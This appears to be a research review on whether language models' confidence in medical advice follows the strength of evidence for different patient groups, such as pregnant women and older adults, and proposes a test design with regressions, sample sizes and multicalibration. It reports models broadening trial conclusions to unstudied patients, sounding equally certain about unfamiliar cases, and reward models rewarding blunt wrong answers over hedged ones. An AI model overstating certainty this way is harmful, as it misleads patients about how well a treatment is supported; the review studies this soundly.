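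Confidence can also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on 19 mental health cases, attributing the same clinical information to a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models gave clinicians something like a specialist's consultation and gave lay users simpler advice with more hedges. A tester who compared a doctor's question about a 60-year-old with an 80-year-old's question about herself could therefore mistake the effect of who is asking for a response to the evidence.

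### How a summary loses the people studied

It is harder to test for cases where a model's confidence should change with the patient group but doesn't. The best evidence about these cases comes from summaries of research. A careful abstract states who took part in a trial, and a summary that omits this detail makes the finding apply to all patients.

The sentence "In the adults studied, who were aged 40 to 75, the drug reduced heart attacks" can be shortened to "The drug reduces heart attacks." The trials justify saying this without a hedge, but only about people like their participants. A reader who asks about an 80-year-old will take the shorter sentence to apply to that patient, with the same certainty the trials provided for younger people. Neither sentence contains a hedge or a percentage, so a tester who looked only for those would see no change in confidence.

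This can hide a lot of uncertainty. In the earlier partial pooling example, if the drug's effects varied widely between groups, the interval for an unstudied group was more than three times as wide as the trial's. The shortened sentence applies the trial's narrower interval to both groups.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden conclusions. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action.

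Experts had also summarized the full articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 25% of the experts' summaries contained one, about 62% of the models' would, so broad conclusions would be about 2.5 times as common, not nearly five times. The comparison covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

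The results for 100 medical abstracts include more models. The second column of figures comes from a prompt with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Broad conclusion, simple prompt | Broad conclusion, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
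| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries because its results did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but the study gives no good reason to treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 differently. Claude's rate was double that of the abstracts and almost identical to ChatGPT's, and the p-values were just on either side of the usual threshold (0.064 for Claude and 0.047 for ChatGPT). All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

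### What counts as too broad?

A conclusion could count as broad just because the summary changed a verb's tense, so these figures don't measure how often summaries dropped the patient group. DeepSeek's summary of a study of weight-loss surgery, for example, kept the patient group (adults with obesity), but the researchers counted it as broader than the original because it used "is associated" where the abstract had "was associated".

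Another of their examples is a trial that compared two drugs for preventing blood clots in people having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. In its summary, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that one drug works better after these operations, without mentioning osteoarthritis. Surgeons also replace hips after fractures, often in frail older people, so the summary seems to cover them too.

In a third example, Llama 3.3 70B kept the patient group but left out other limits. The abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specified doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that it did not affect their body mass index. The model called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

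Peters and Chin-Yee judged claims against the original text and didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified. Some probably were, since raters using GRADE can often apply a result to people of other ages. Broader claims are most concerning for groups such as pregnant women.

Many of the broadened conclusions contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A summary can therefore sound more cautious than the abstract while making a claim about more people.

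In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) studied how readers interpret unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople considered such statements more generalisable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still.

This suggests how confidence could fail to change with the patient group even without a careless summary. A scientist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" has the trial participants in mind, but a model interprets the sentence as applying more widely, and a patient who reads the model's answer applies it to herself. *Generics in science communication* gives the models' wider interpretation as a possible reason for their broad summaries. The study measured ratings of sentences, though, so it didn't test whether models that rate them highly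 also write broader summaries.

### The same score for an unfamiliar patient

Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, reports more directly that confidence can stay the same across patients. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Lange describes models making fluent recommendations about patients whose context was absent from their training, with the same numerical confidence as for textbook cases. The article gives no figures and doesn't name the models.

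Lange and colleagues' papers on the subject don't include this comparison either. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for medical AI that asks questions and states its limits. Its example is a largely fictional system that examines a 78-year-old's chest X-ray and warns that it was trained mostly on younger patients. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements.

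A companion paper by Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the design with two small OpenAI models on 200 difficult cases. GPT-4.1-mini asked an appropriate clarifying question in 7.8% of its original responses and 97.3% of its responses with the new design. It also hedged more with the new design. The researchers didn't compare familiar patients with unfamiliar ones, so hedging could have increased equally for both, which would lower confidence without making it depend on the patient.

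Lange's observation is plausible because some models state nearly the same confidence for everything. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) found this in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* when they gave tables of clinical data to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Such a model will state about the same confidence for an unfamiliar patient as for a textbook case, whatever it has learned about either. Larger models vary their stated confidence more, but no one has tested whether they lower it for unfamiliar patients.

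### What the women's health benchmarks leave out

Two benchmarks focus on a patient group with well-documented evidence gaps. For *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) wrote 47 scenarios with clinicians and tested 22 models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 72.1%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (67.1%) and GPT-5.4 (66.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the main judge, which may have biased the scores towards Claude models.

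Three of the 23 criteria in *WHBench* concern whether an answer has the right degree of certainty, deals properly with changing evidence and expresses appropriate uncertainty. They account for 10 of the 92 available points. But no evidence grade specifies how certain each answer should be, so the judge has to decide. When GPT-5.4 judged the same responses as Claude, the two agreed only weakly on the uncertainty category (kappa 0.19). That category also includes whether the answer refers the patient to a doctor when necessary, so agreement on uncertainty alone could be stronger or weaker.

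Maurya and colleagues told every model to state its level of certainty and to say when guidelines had recently changed. Someone asking a chatbot about menopause is unlikely to give those instructions, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use.

The other benchmark, Gruber and colleagues' set of 96 previously failed questions, doesn't score confidence. Thirteen models failed about 60% of the questions, and GPT-5 did best, with 53% correct. A high failure rate is unsurprising for questions selected this way. A model passed if it avoided the specific error the experts had recorded, even if it made others.

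Neither benchmark pairs a question about a woman with the same question about a man. A model could be equally overconfident about both sexes, or much more overconfident about women, and get the same score. Such pairs could show that a model fails to adjust its confidence to the evidence only if the evidence were stronger for one sex than the other. A question about a heart drug tested mostly in men would meet this requirement, but many questions about contraception have no male counterpart.

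*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, covers more groups. Its judge flags advice that is biased, or that is clearly inapplicable or unsafe for patients of a certain age, sex, ethnicity or state of health. It would flag an answer that recommended a drug known to be dangerous in pregnancy to a pregnant patient, but would probably miss one that recommended a statin to an 80-year-old with diabetes without mentioning how little research covers such patients, because the advice itself is reasonable.

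### Warnings can be too confident as well

A model that warns against a treatment isn't necessarily unsure about it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asked six models for advice on quitting smoking. An automated count of drug names suggested that they recommended prescription drugs to pregnant users about as often as to other people. Reading the responses showed that five of the models mostly named the drugs to warn pregnant users against them, with sentences such as "do not use varenicline (Chantix)". The sixth, Grok 4.3, left out most of the drug names when given the study's added prompt and referred the user to a prenatal provider.

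The models' answers changed with the patient group. A flat prohibition may be the safest advice, but it expresses high confidence, and the USPSTF calls the evidence on these drugs in pregnancy insufficient. An answer whose confidence matched the strength of the evidence could still advise against the drug, but it would give the lack of research as the reason.

### The nearest test so far

No published study appears to have compared a model's confidence across patient groups whose evidence had been graded separately. The closest is *From Mutation to Medication* (2026), which concerns a genetically defined subgroup of cancer patients, those whose tumours have mutations that make a drug ineffective. Two databases, CIViC and JAX-CKB, grade the evidence for each case of resistance from A (strongest) to D (weakest).

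The study reports, for each evidence grade, how differently a model treated resistance cases and comparison cases. For Claude Opus 5, the difference was 60 percentage points for B-grade findings from CIViC, 51 for C and 21 for D. For GPT-4.1, it was 56, 32 and 13. The drop was steeper with JAX-CKB, where GPT-4.1's difference was 93 points at grade A and slightly below zero at grade D. The models' recommendations therefore depended more on a resistance finding when the evidence for it was stronger.

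This is the most encouraging result for any patient subgroup, but it concerns what the models recommended, not how confident they were. The study also collected the models' stated confidence, but its main summary compares confidence in correct refusals of a drug with confidence in mistaken endorsements. It doesn't compare confidence when the evidence is strong with confidence when it is weak.

The pattern could also reflect how well known each finding is. Textbooks and guidelines repeat the best-supported resistance mutations, while a D-grade finding may appear in a single laboratory paper. A model that had never learned the obscure findings would show the same decline from A to D. For age, sex and pregnancy, how well known a drug is often doesn't match the strength of the evidence, because a drug can be famous for its effects in one group and almost unstudied in another.

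## How could one test confidence against evidence across patient groups?

Researchers have compared models' confidence with evidence grades and, separately, across patient groups. Answering the question requires making both comparisons in the same test. The design proposed below combines existing methods from evidence grading, experiments that change one detail of a question, and the statistics of model evaluation. Nobody seems to have run such a test, so the confidence figures in the examples are invented.

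### Step 1: define each question and date its grade

Each question names a treatment, a comparison, an outcome and a population, and has a grade for the strength of the evidence on exactly that combination. For example, one could ask whether varenicline (a drug that reduces nicotine cravings) plus counselling makes pregnant smokers more likely to have quit by the time they give birth than counselling alone. "Does varenicline work in pregnancy?" is too vague to grade because it leaves out the comparison and the outcome.

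The tester should take the evidence grade for each patient group from a review or guideline that rated the evidence for that group, and record the source's date. If no such rating exists, two experts have to grade the evidence, including any from other groups that reasonably applies.

A single evidence grade can cover treatments with different amounts of evidence. The USPSTF's *Tobacco Smoking Cessation in Adults, Including Pregnant Persons* (2021) gives one grade, I for insufficient evidence, to all drugs that might help pregnant smokers quit. But the panel found a few trials of nicotine replacement in pregnant smokers, most of which leaned towards a benefit without reaching statistical significance, and no studies of varenicline or bupropion in this group. A tester should ask about each drug separately and have experts grade the evidence for each.

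The tester also has to specify which claim the confidence applies to. One way is to ask the model to divide 100% among three verdicts: the treatment improves the outcome, makes little or no difference, or worsens it. The largest share is the model's confidence. A model can then put 90% on "little or no difference" if good trials have found no effect, or spread its percentages out if hardly anyone has studied the question. "The evidence is insufficient" shouldn't be an option, because a model could put 95% on it and would then be scored as highly confident when it is unsure what the treatment does.

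### Step 2: change only the patient

Mariya found that two models were less accurate on an Arabic medical benchmark than on an English one, but did not attribute the difference to language, because the benchmarks also differed in subject, level and number of options. Comparing a set of questions about pregnancy with an unrelated set about other adults would have the same problem. Writing each question twice and changing only the patient would avoid it.

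The USPSTF's grades for ways to quit smoking show which pairs a test needs:

| Way to quit | Adults who are not pregnant | Pregnant patients | Confidence in pregnancy should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | A | A | Stay the same |
| Approved drugs | A | I | Fall |
| E-cigarettes | I | I | Stay the same |

The drug questions are a contrast pair, in which the evidence is weaker for one group. The other two pairs are controls, in which the evidence is about equally strong or equally weak for both groups. Without controls, a tester could mistake a reaction to the word "pregnant" for a reaction to the evidence. Suppose a model's confidence falls by 12 points on the drug question and by 11 on the counselling question. Then only one of the 12 points can be a response to weaker evidence.

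A few contrast pairs should have better evidence for the group that researchers usually neglect. Zinc for diarrhoea is a candidate, since researchers have tested it far more in children than in adults. A model that expresses less confidence whenever a question is about children would get that pair wrong.

Both versions should describe a patient, in the same place and in sentences of similar length. Testoni and Calixto found that even adding the word "heterosexual" slightly lowered most models' accuracy, so comparing "a pregnant smoker" with an undescribed smoker would mix up the effect of pregnancy with that of adding any detail.

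### Step 3: measure confidence in three ways

The model should answer each question in a new conversation, since *AMEL* (2026) found that accumulated messages shift models' judgments by about 0.17 standard deviations. Within that conversation, it should divide 100% among the possible verdicts. The format should be the same for every patient group, because changing how researchers ask for confidence can affect the model's answer more than changing the patient does.

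In another conversation, the model answers the question in its own words, without being asked how sure it is. Before raters score how certain the answer sounds about the treatment's effect, someone should replace every mention of the patient group with "these patients", so that the raters' own views about pregnancy don't influence the scores. Jiang and colleagues, whose rubric for clinical answers is untested, advise freezing the scoring rules and then checking agreement between raters on answers that nobody has scored. If the rules change partway through, the raters should rescore every affected answer.

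To measure internal confidence, the tester can use the token probabilities of the three verdicts or count how often ten repeated answers agree. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, to get steadier answers. At a temperature of zero, a model that favours one verdict by 60% to 40% would give that verdict every time and so look certain.

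A test should ask the model both versions of the question, rather than ask whether it would be less sure about a pregnant patient. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Zeng and colleagues in which models often mispredicted how a changed prompt would affect their own answers.

### Step 4: fit a regression

Let g be the number of steps below high certainty, from 0 for high to 3 for very low, and let P be 1 for pregnant patients and 0 for adults in general. The tester then fits

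C = β₀ + β₁g + β₂P + β₃(g × P) + u + e

where C is confidence, u is a shift shared by all questions about the same treatment, and e is whatever remains. Suppose the averages come out like this:

| Certainty of evidence | Adults in general | Pregnant patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 88% | −2 |
| Moderate | 84% | 87% | +3 |
| Low | 78% | 86% | +8 |
| Very low | 72% | 85% | +13 |

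The intercept, β₀, is 90, the confidence for adults in general when the evidence is high. The grade coefficient, β₁, is −6, so confidence for adults in general falls by 6 points for each grade the evidence drops. The group coefficient, β₂, is −2, so when the evidence is high, confidence is 2 points lower for pregnant patients than for adults in general. The interaction, β₃, is +5, the difference between the two groups' slopes. The slope for pregnant patients is therefore −6 + 5 = −1, so their confidence score falls by only 1 point per grade.

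The group coefficient, β₂, is easy to misread because it depends on where g is zero. Here g is zero at high certainty and β₂ is −2, which suggests that the model is more cautious in pregnancy. If g were zero midway between moderate and low certainty, the same data would give a β₂ of +5.5, which suggests that the model is bolder in pregnancy. The interaction is +5 in both cases.

Group averages could hide the problem completely. Suppose 60% of the questions about adults in general have high-certainty evidence, 20% moderate, 15% low and 5% very low, while the shares for pregnant patients are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Average confidence is then 86% in both groups, so the model appears to treat them alike. But if its confidence in pregnancy had still started at 88% and had fallen by 6 points per grade, as it did for other adults, the pregnancy average would have been 76%. Leaving out the interaction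 between evidence grade and patient group would also mislead. With equal numbers of questions at each grade, the combined slope is 3.5 points per grade, which suggests that confidence modestly tracks the evidence but is wrong for both groups.

The slope of confidence against evidence grade may vary across treatments and wordings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends regressions that allow for this variation, and paired differences whenever the same item appears under two conditions. For matched questions, the tester would subtract the model's confidence for one patient from its confidence for the other and check whether this difference follows the difference in evidence grade.

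### How steep should the slope be?

GRADE attaches no probabilities to its levels, so it gives no basis for judging whether 6 points per grade is too few. One clue is how often estimates at each grade hold up as new studies arrive. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans (2015) graded 160 bodies of evidence to test this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*. By their strictest definition of stability, 71% of the estimates graded high stayed stable, compared with 54% of those in the bottom grade, a drop of 17 points over three steps, or about 6 points per grade. Experts had expected a much steeper drop, from at least 86% to at most 33%.

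These figures are a rough guide, because only 17 bodies of evidence had a high grade and an estimate can change in size while still favouring the same treatment. But they suggest that a model's confidence should not collapse when the certainty of the evidence is low.

The steps between grades of evidence may also be unequal. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* compared Cochrane meta-analyses before and after updates between 2016 and 2021, and concluded that moderate-certainty evidence may be as unstable as lower-certainty evidence. If so, confidence could reasonably drop between high and moderate and then level off. A straight line would fit that pattern badly, so the tester should also estimate average confidence at each grade separately.

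### Other reasons for confidence to change

A question's wording can reveal its evidence grade. It largely did in Tayebi Arasteh's collection, where a words-only classifier outperformed the readout from models' activations. The tester should write every question from one neutral template, then train a words-only classifier on the finished set. If the classifier can predict the grades of questions about treatments it hasn't seen, the template needs more work. Tayebi Arasteh also compared claims that had different grades but nearly identical wording, so counting words couldn't help. Matched questions also prevent this, except that they still name the patient group, so they need control pairs.

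The effect of familiarity is harder to remove. Holding the treatment constant helps, but a model's training data may contain far more about statins in 60-year-olds than about statins in pregnancy, regardless of the quality of the research. A tester can measure familiarity by counting papers about each combination of treatment and group, or by asking the model simple factual questions about it, and add the result to the regression. The test should also include familiar topics with weak evidence and unfamiliar topics with strong evidence, such as cannabis, which has a large literature with no high-certainty findings, and an obscure drug with two excellent trials.

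A model may also be less confident about poorly studied questions because it gets more of them wrong. To check this, the tester can record whether each verdict matches the review's best estimate and add that to the regression. If the grade coefficient then falls to about zero, confidence was probably following accuracy. The check is least reliable for evidence of very low certainty, where the best estimate may be wrong.

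General caution can also look like evidence tracking. Developers have good reasons to make models careful about pregnancy, and a model might hedge every answer that mentions it. Testers can detect this with control pairs that have strong evidence, and with questions that call for a firm answer to a pregnant or soon-to-be pregnant patient, such as whether folic acid prevents neural tube defects. When scoring free answers, raters should also ignore standard advice to see a doctor, because it doesn't reflect how well researchers have studied the treatment.

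### When the grades are at fault

A model that has memorised a review may reproduce its grade. This would look as if the model's confidence followed the evidence, but it wouldn't help with the many patient groups that have no grade of their own. The best control is a set of reviews published after the model's training data ended, covering studies published before then. The model could have learned about the studies but not the grades. With web search switched off, the tester can compare the slope of confidence against evidence grade on these reviews with the slope on older ones. A much flatter slope on the newer reviews would suggest memorisation.

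Grades also go out of date. The USPSTF is updating its page on smoking, and STAREE has already changed the evidence on statins after 75. A model's training data can't include trials published after the cut-off date, so the fairest label is the grade that the evidence supported on that date. For a model that searches the web, the fairest label is the grade on the day of the test. If *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* is right, grades below high need rechecking most often.

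Disagreement among graders can create a false difference between patient groups. Random errors in the grades shrink the measured slope to roughly the true slope multiplied by the grades' reliability. Suppose a model's confidence truly falls by 6 points per grade in both groups, but the grades have a reliability of 0.8 for adults in general and 0.4 for pregnant patients, because raters disagree about how far evidence from other adults applies in pregnancy. The measured slopes will then be about 4.8 and 2.4 points, and the model will seem to respond half as strongly to the evidence in pregnancy.

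Gartlehner and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.56 between their graders. Averaging the grades of four such graders would raise the reliability to about 0.84. The tester should measure reliability separately in each patient group and correct that group's slope for it.

Some groups have hardly any high-certainty evidence. Only one of the 131 graded recommendations on off-label drugs for children had a high grade, so a slope for children would be estimated almost entirely from the lower three grades. If confidence drops mainly between high and moderate, the slope for children would look flatter for that reason alone. The tester should compare groups only over grades that are reasonably common in both.

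### How many questions?

Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of each question. The number of pairs needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest average change worth detecting, ω² is the variance of the true change across pairs, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of repeated answers to each version, and K is the number of repeats. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires 969 questions.

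Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points both for the true change in confidence across pairs and for repeated answers to the same question. With ten repeats of each version, the variance of the measured change is 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Comparing contrast pairs with control pairs doubles the variance. To detect a fall that is 5 points larger on the contrast pairs, the tester needs 2 × 7.85 × 120 / 25, or 76 pairs of each kind. With a single answer to each version, the number rises to 189. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 63, so after about ten repeats, writing more questions is more useful.

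Showing that the model's confidence stays the same on control pairs is harder, because the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie within a margin the tester considers negligible. A margin of 3 points either way requires about 141 control pairs.

Slopes need more questions still. If confidence varies by 15 points between questions of the same grade, and each group has equal numbers of questions at all four grades, the requirements are as follows:

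| What the test has to detect or show | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| A fall 5 points larger on contrast pairs | 76 pairs of each kind |
| A change of less than 3 points on control pairs | 141 control pairs |
| Slopes that differ by 5 points per grade | 116 questions per group |
| Slopes that differ by 3 points per grade | 316 questions per group |

For the last row, a tester would need 79 high-certainty questions for each group, and there may not be that many for pregnant patients or children. If the grades were as unevenly mixed as in the off-label recommendations for children, the tester would need about two and a half times as many questions to measure the slope as well as with an even mix. Starting with the matched pairs is therefore more realistic.

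These numbers hold only if the questions are independent. If a tester writes three questions about each treatment, one per outcome, and the model's confidence has a correlation of 0.4 across them, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.8. Even a weak correlation matters when each item has many answers. *AMEL* collected 8,387 scores on 63 items, with a correlation of 0.066 within items, and estimated that they held as much information as about 870 independent scores. Miller found that on one reading test, ignoring the correlation between questions made the standard error a third of its correct size. *evalci* (2026) is a free software library for these calculations.

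Testing seven patient groups, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests, would require about 60% more questions per group. Small effects are also easy to miss. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models used in place of survey respondents, could reliably detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations with 100 paired observations. Changing the respondent's gender had an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations, which would have taken about 545 pairs to detect reliably.

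### Multicalibration

Machine-learning researchers already have a method for protecting small groups from errors that cancel out in the total. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and c for the model's confidence, the exact condition is

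Pr(Y = 1 | c = p, patient in G) = p

for every confidence level p and every group G. The groups can overlap. A woman of 80 with diabetes belongs to the women, to the over-75s, to the people with diabetes, and to any combination of these that the tester includes.

Multicalibration allows confidence to differ between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genetic test can predict the disease more often for Ashkenazi Jews if its predictions are accurate both inside and outside that group.

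To multicalibrate a model, a program searches for the group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by how many answers it affects. If the model gives answers about pregnant patients with 90% confidence but only 70% of them are right, the program lowers the confidence on those answers to 70%. This can disturb the calibration of an overlapping group, so the program checks every group again and repeats until the remaining errors are small.

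*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to four older models with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers formed groups by clustering similar questions or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it involved mathematics. None of the groups were patient groups. On the medical questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the average squared calibration error fell from 0.062 to 0.006, or from a typical error of about 25 percentage points to about 8. A simple rescaling of all the confidence scores, which ignored the groups, reduced it almost as much, to 0.007. Using groups helped much more clearly in some other subjects.

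The definition that Detommaso and colleagues use allows larger errors for smaller groups, because the permitted squared error is a constant divided by the group's share of the data. If the constant is 0.001, the typical error can be about 3 percentage points for the whole population but about 22 for a group that makes up 2% of it. The program can also overfit a small group by correcting for chance errors. The researchers reduced this problem by correcting over wider ranges of confidence and stopping when results on separate data no longer improved.

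Conformal prediction, another common method, also provides a guarantee that applies on average. It gives a set of answers that should include the correct one at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time, and the set is larger when the model is less confident. Mariya found that the actual rate was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings tested. But a method can meet a 90% target overall and still miss it badly for pregnant patients.

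### Why multicalibration does not guarantee evidence tracking

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that predicting a group's average for every member is perfectly calibrated for that group. A model could therefore pass a calibration test on pregnancy questions by being equally confident in all its answers, like the model that was always "75% sure", even if the evidence was strong for some and weak for others.

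A tester can fix this by treating pregnancy questions with very low certainty evidence as a separate group, within which confidence would have to match accuracy. But a model that has memorised the guidelines behind the answer key can be as accurate where the evidence is weak as where it is strong. Multicalibration would then require it to be just as confident about treatments that hardly anyone has tested in pregnancy.

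Multicalibration also requires knowing which answers are correct, whereas the regression requires only grades of the evidence. If nobody has studied a treatment in pregnant patients, experts can agree that the evidence is very weak long before anyone knows whether the treatment works.

### Passing and failing

A tester should set the thresholds before seeing any results. One reasonable minimum is a fall of 3 points per grade, half the rate at which estimates became less stable in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues. A model passes for a patient group if the whole confidence interval for its slope is steeper than this minimum, and fails if the whole interval is shallower. If the interval includes 3, the test was too small to show whether the model passes.

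In the example, with 316 questions per group, the model would pass for adults in general, because the interval for the slope would run from a fall of about 4.5 points to a fall of 7.5. It would fail for pregnant patients, because the interval would run from a rise of 0.5 points to a fall of 2.5. With 116 questions per group, the interval for pregnant patients would include a fall of 3 points, so the result would be inconclusive.

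The model must also pass the test on control pairs, where its confidence should change by less than 3 points. The table shows how to interpret the results from both kinds of pair together when the evidence in the contrast pairs is three grades weaker for pregnant patients. It applies when the intervals are narrow enough to make each result clear.

| Change in confidence, contrast pairs | Change in confidence, control pairs | Result |
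|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 | Pass |
| −2 | 0 | Fail: little response to weaker evidence |
| −15 | −14 | Fail: general caution about pregnancy |
| +4 | 0 | Fail: more confident when evidence is weaker |

The tester should report results separately for the model's stated percentages, its wording and its internal confidence. The percentages could follow the evidence even if the wording didn't, and most users see only the wording. If internal confidence fell as the evidence weakened but the percentages and wording stayed the same, the model would have usable information about the strength of the evidence that its answers left out.

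A model could pass and still be poorly calibrated. If its confidence fell from 99% to 87% over three grades, it would meet the minimum, but its confidence could still be far too high. It is also unclear how well people would do, so specialists in evidence grading should answer a sample of the same questions from memory and give their confidence on the same percentage scale. If their confidence fell by only 2 points per grade, a minimum of 3 would be hard to defend.

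## Why does confidence depart from the evidence, and what brings it closer?

A model's confidence could fail to follow the evidence for at least four reasons. It may depend on how often a claim appeared in the training text. Later training may have rewarded a confident tone. The model may lack access to the relevant studies, or the medical literature may overstate the certainty of its findings. Researchers have tested remedies for the first three, mostly on trivia and exam questions. None of those experiments used graded medical evidence, so applying their results to under-studied patients is an inference.

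### Familiarity

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested six older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) on who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. Confidence was the average probability a model assigned to the tokens in its answer. The researchers couldn't see the models' training data, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They measured an answer's fame by how many language editions cover it, and its association with the question by how many articles mention both the answer and the question's subject.

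When GPT-3.5 was wrong, 40% to 70% of its answers, depending on the subject, were more famous than the correct one, such as a better-known director. Another 20% to 40% were more closely associated with the question, such as a film's producer. But its typical wrong answer about a film was less famous than the right one (a median of 5 language editions against 21). The effect of fame was clearest in basketball, where the model kept giving the same well-known cities.

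Ni and colleagues then correlated confidence with association among wrong answers only, holding fame constant. The correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs, but only from −0.10 to 0.04 for basketball. Articles rarely mention a player together with any city, so association hardly varied in the basketball data. The pattern was as strong in larger Qwen models as in smaller ones.

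As a remedy, the researchers trained a small network to predict from a model's confidence and the popularity measures whether an answer was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Their own comparison shows that popularity had little to do with this:

| What the correction used | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.356 | 0.839 |
| Confidence alone, simple rescaling | 0.038 | 0.837 |
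| Confidence alone, small network | 0.052 | 0.840 |
| Confidence and association, small network | 0.050 | 0.877 |

Two corrections that used confidence alone removed most of the calibration error, but temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.204. Association helped separate right answers from wrong ones, which is a different task from calibration.

That benefit may not carry over to medicine. Articles that mention a film usually mention its director, so a close association is a good sign that the answer is right. But many medical texts can repeat an untested practice. Stroke guidelines mentioned compression stockings for years, so a correction based on association would have raised a model's confidence in the stockings. It would do the same for cannabis, which has a large literature and no high-certainty findings. The number of sound trials in the patient group would be a better signal, but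 someone would have to count them.

Models know less about rarely mentioned medical facts. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 28,375 facts from a clinical database, each linking two terms, such as a disease and its treatment. For 81% of these facts, fewer than ten documents in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, mention both terms. BioMedLM, a model trained mostly on PubMed, was 23% less accurate on those facts than on facts whose terms appear together in at least 1,000 documents, partly because many of the rare facts came from questions with several right answers.

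Yi and colleagues also tried editing the models by changing some of their weights to insert facts. The best method greatly improved BioMedLM's accuracy, but accuracy on rare facts stayed 16% below accuracy on common ones. Editing is also limited when a treatment is untested, because nobody knows whether it works and a developer could only insert the fact that it hasn't been tested.

In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the features of 10,892 rare diseases. For every model, the features shared with the experts' list typically made up less than 10% of all features on either list. This low overlap exaggerates the gaps in the models' knowledge, since a diagnostic program ranked diseases almost as well with the models' lists as with the experts'.

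Unlike the two previous studies, *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence. The researchers gave models the symptoms of real patients and asked for a diagnosis. Eight small open models put the right disease first in about 40% of cases when it affected at least one person in 100,000, and in at most 4.6% when it was rarer. Their stated confidence remained far too high for the rarer diseases. How often texts mention a disease may not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because the drop hardly shrank when the researchers compared diseases mentioned about equally often. However, they had few such pairs.

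Better confidence scores can't make a model reliable if it is nearly always wrong. If a model is right in a share p of cases and answers only the share c where it is most confident, its accuracy on those answers is at most p/c. With p at 4.6% and c at 10%, even perfect confidence scores would leave more than half of the answers wrong. DeepSeek's much larger V4 models were right in 16% to 22% of the rarest cases, so they would gain more from better confidence scores.

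### Rewards for a confident tone

After training a language model on text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate model, called a reward model, is trained to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards. If raters prefer firm answers, hedged answers receive lower rewards even when the doubt is justified.

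Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a bias against hedged answers in all five reward models they tested, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. The researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five models scored blunt wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, although a good reward model should do the reverse. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which reviews research on how models express doubt, describes similar findings in earlier reward models.

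The same researchers reduced the bias without retraining. They compared a reward model's activations for hedged and blunt versions of the same answers, which gave them a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each new activation h:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

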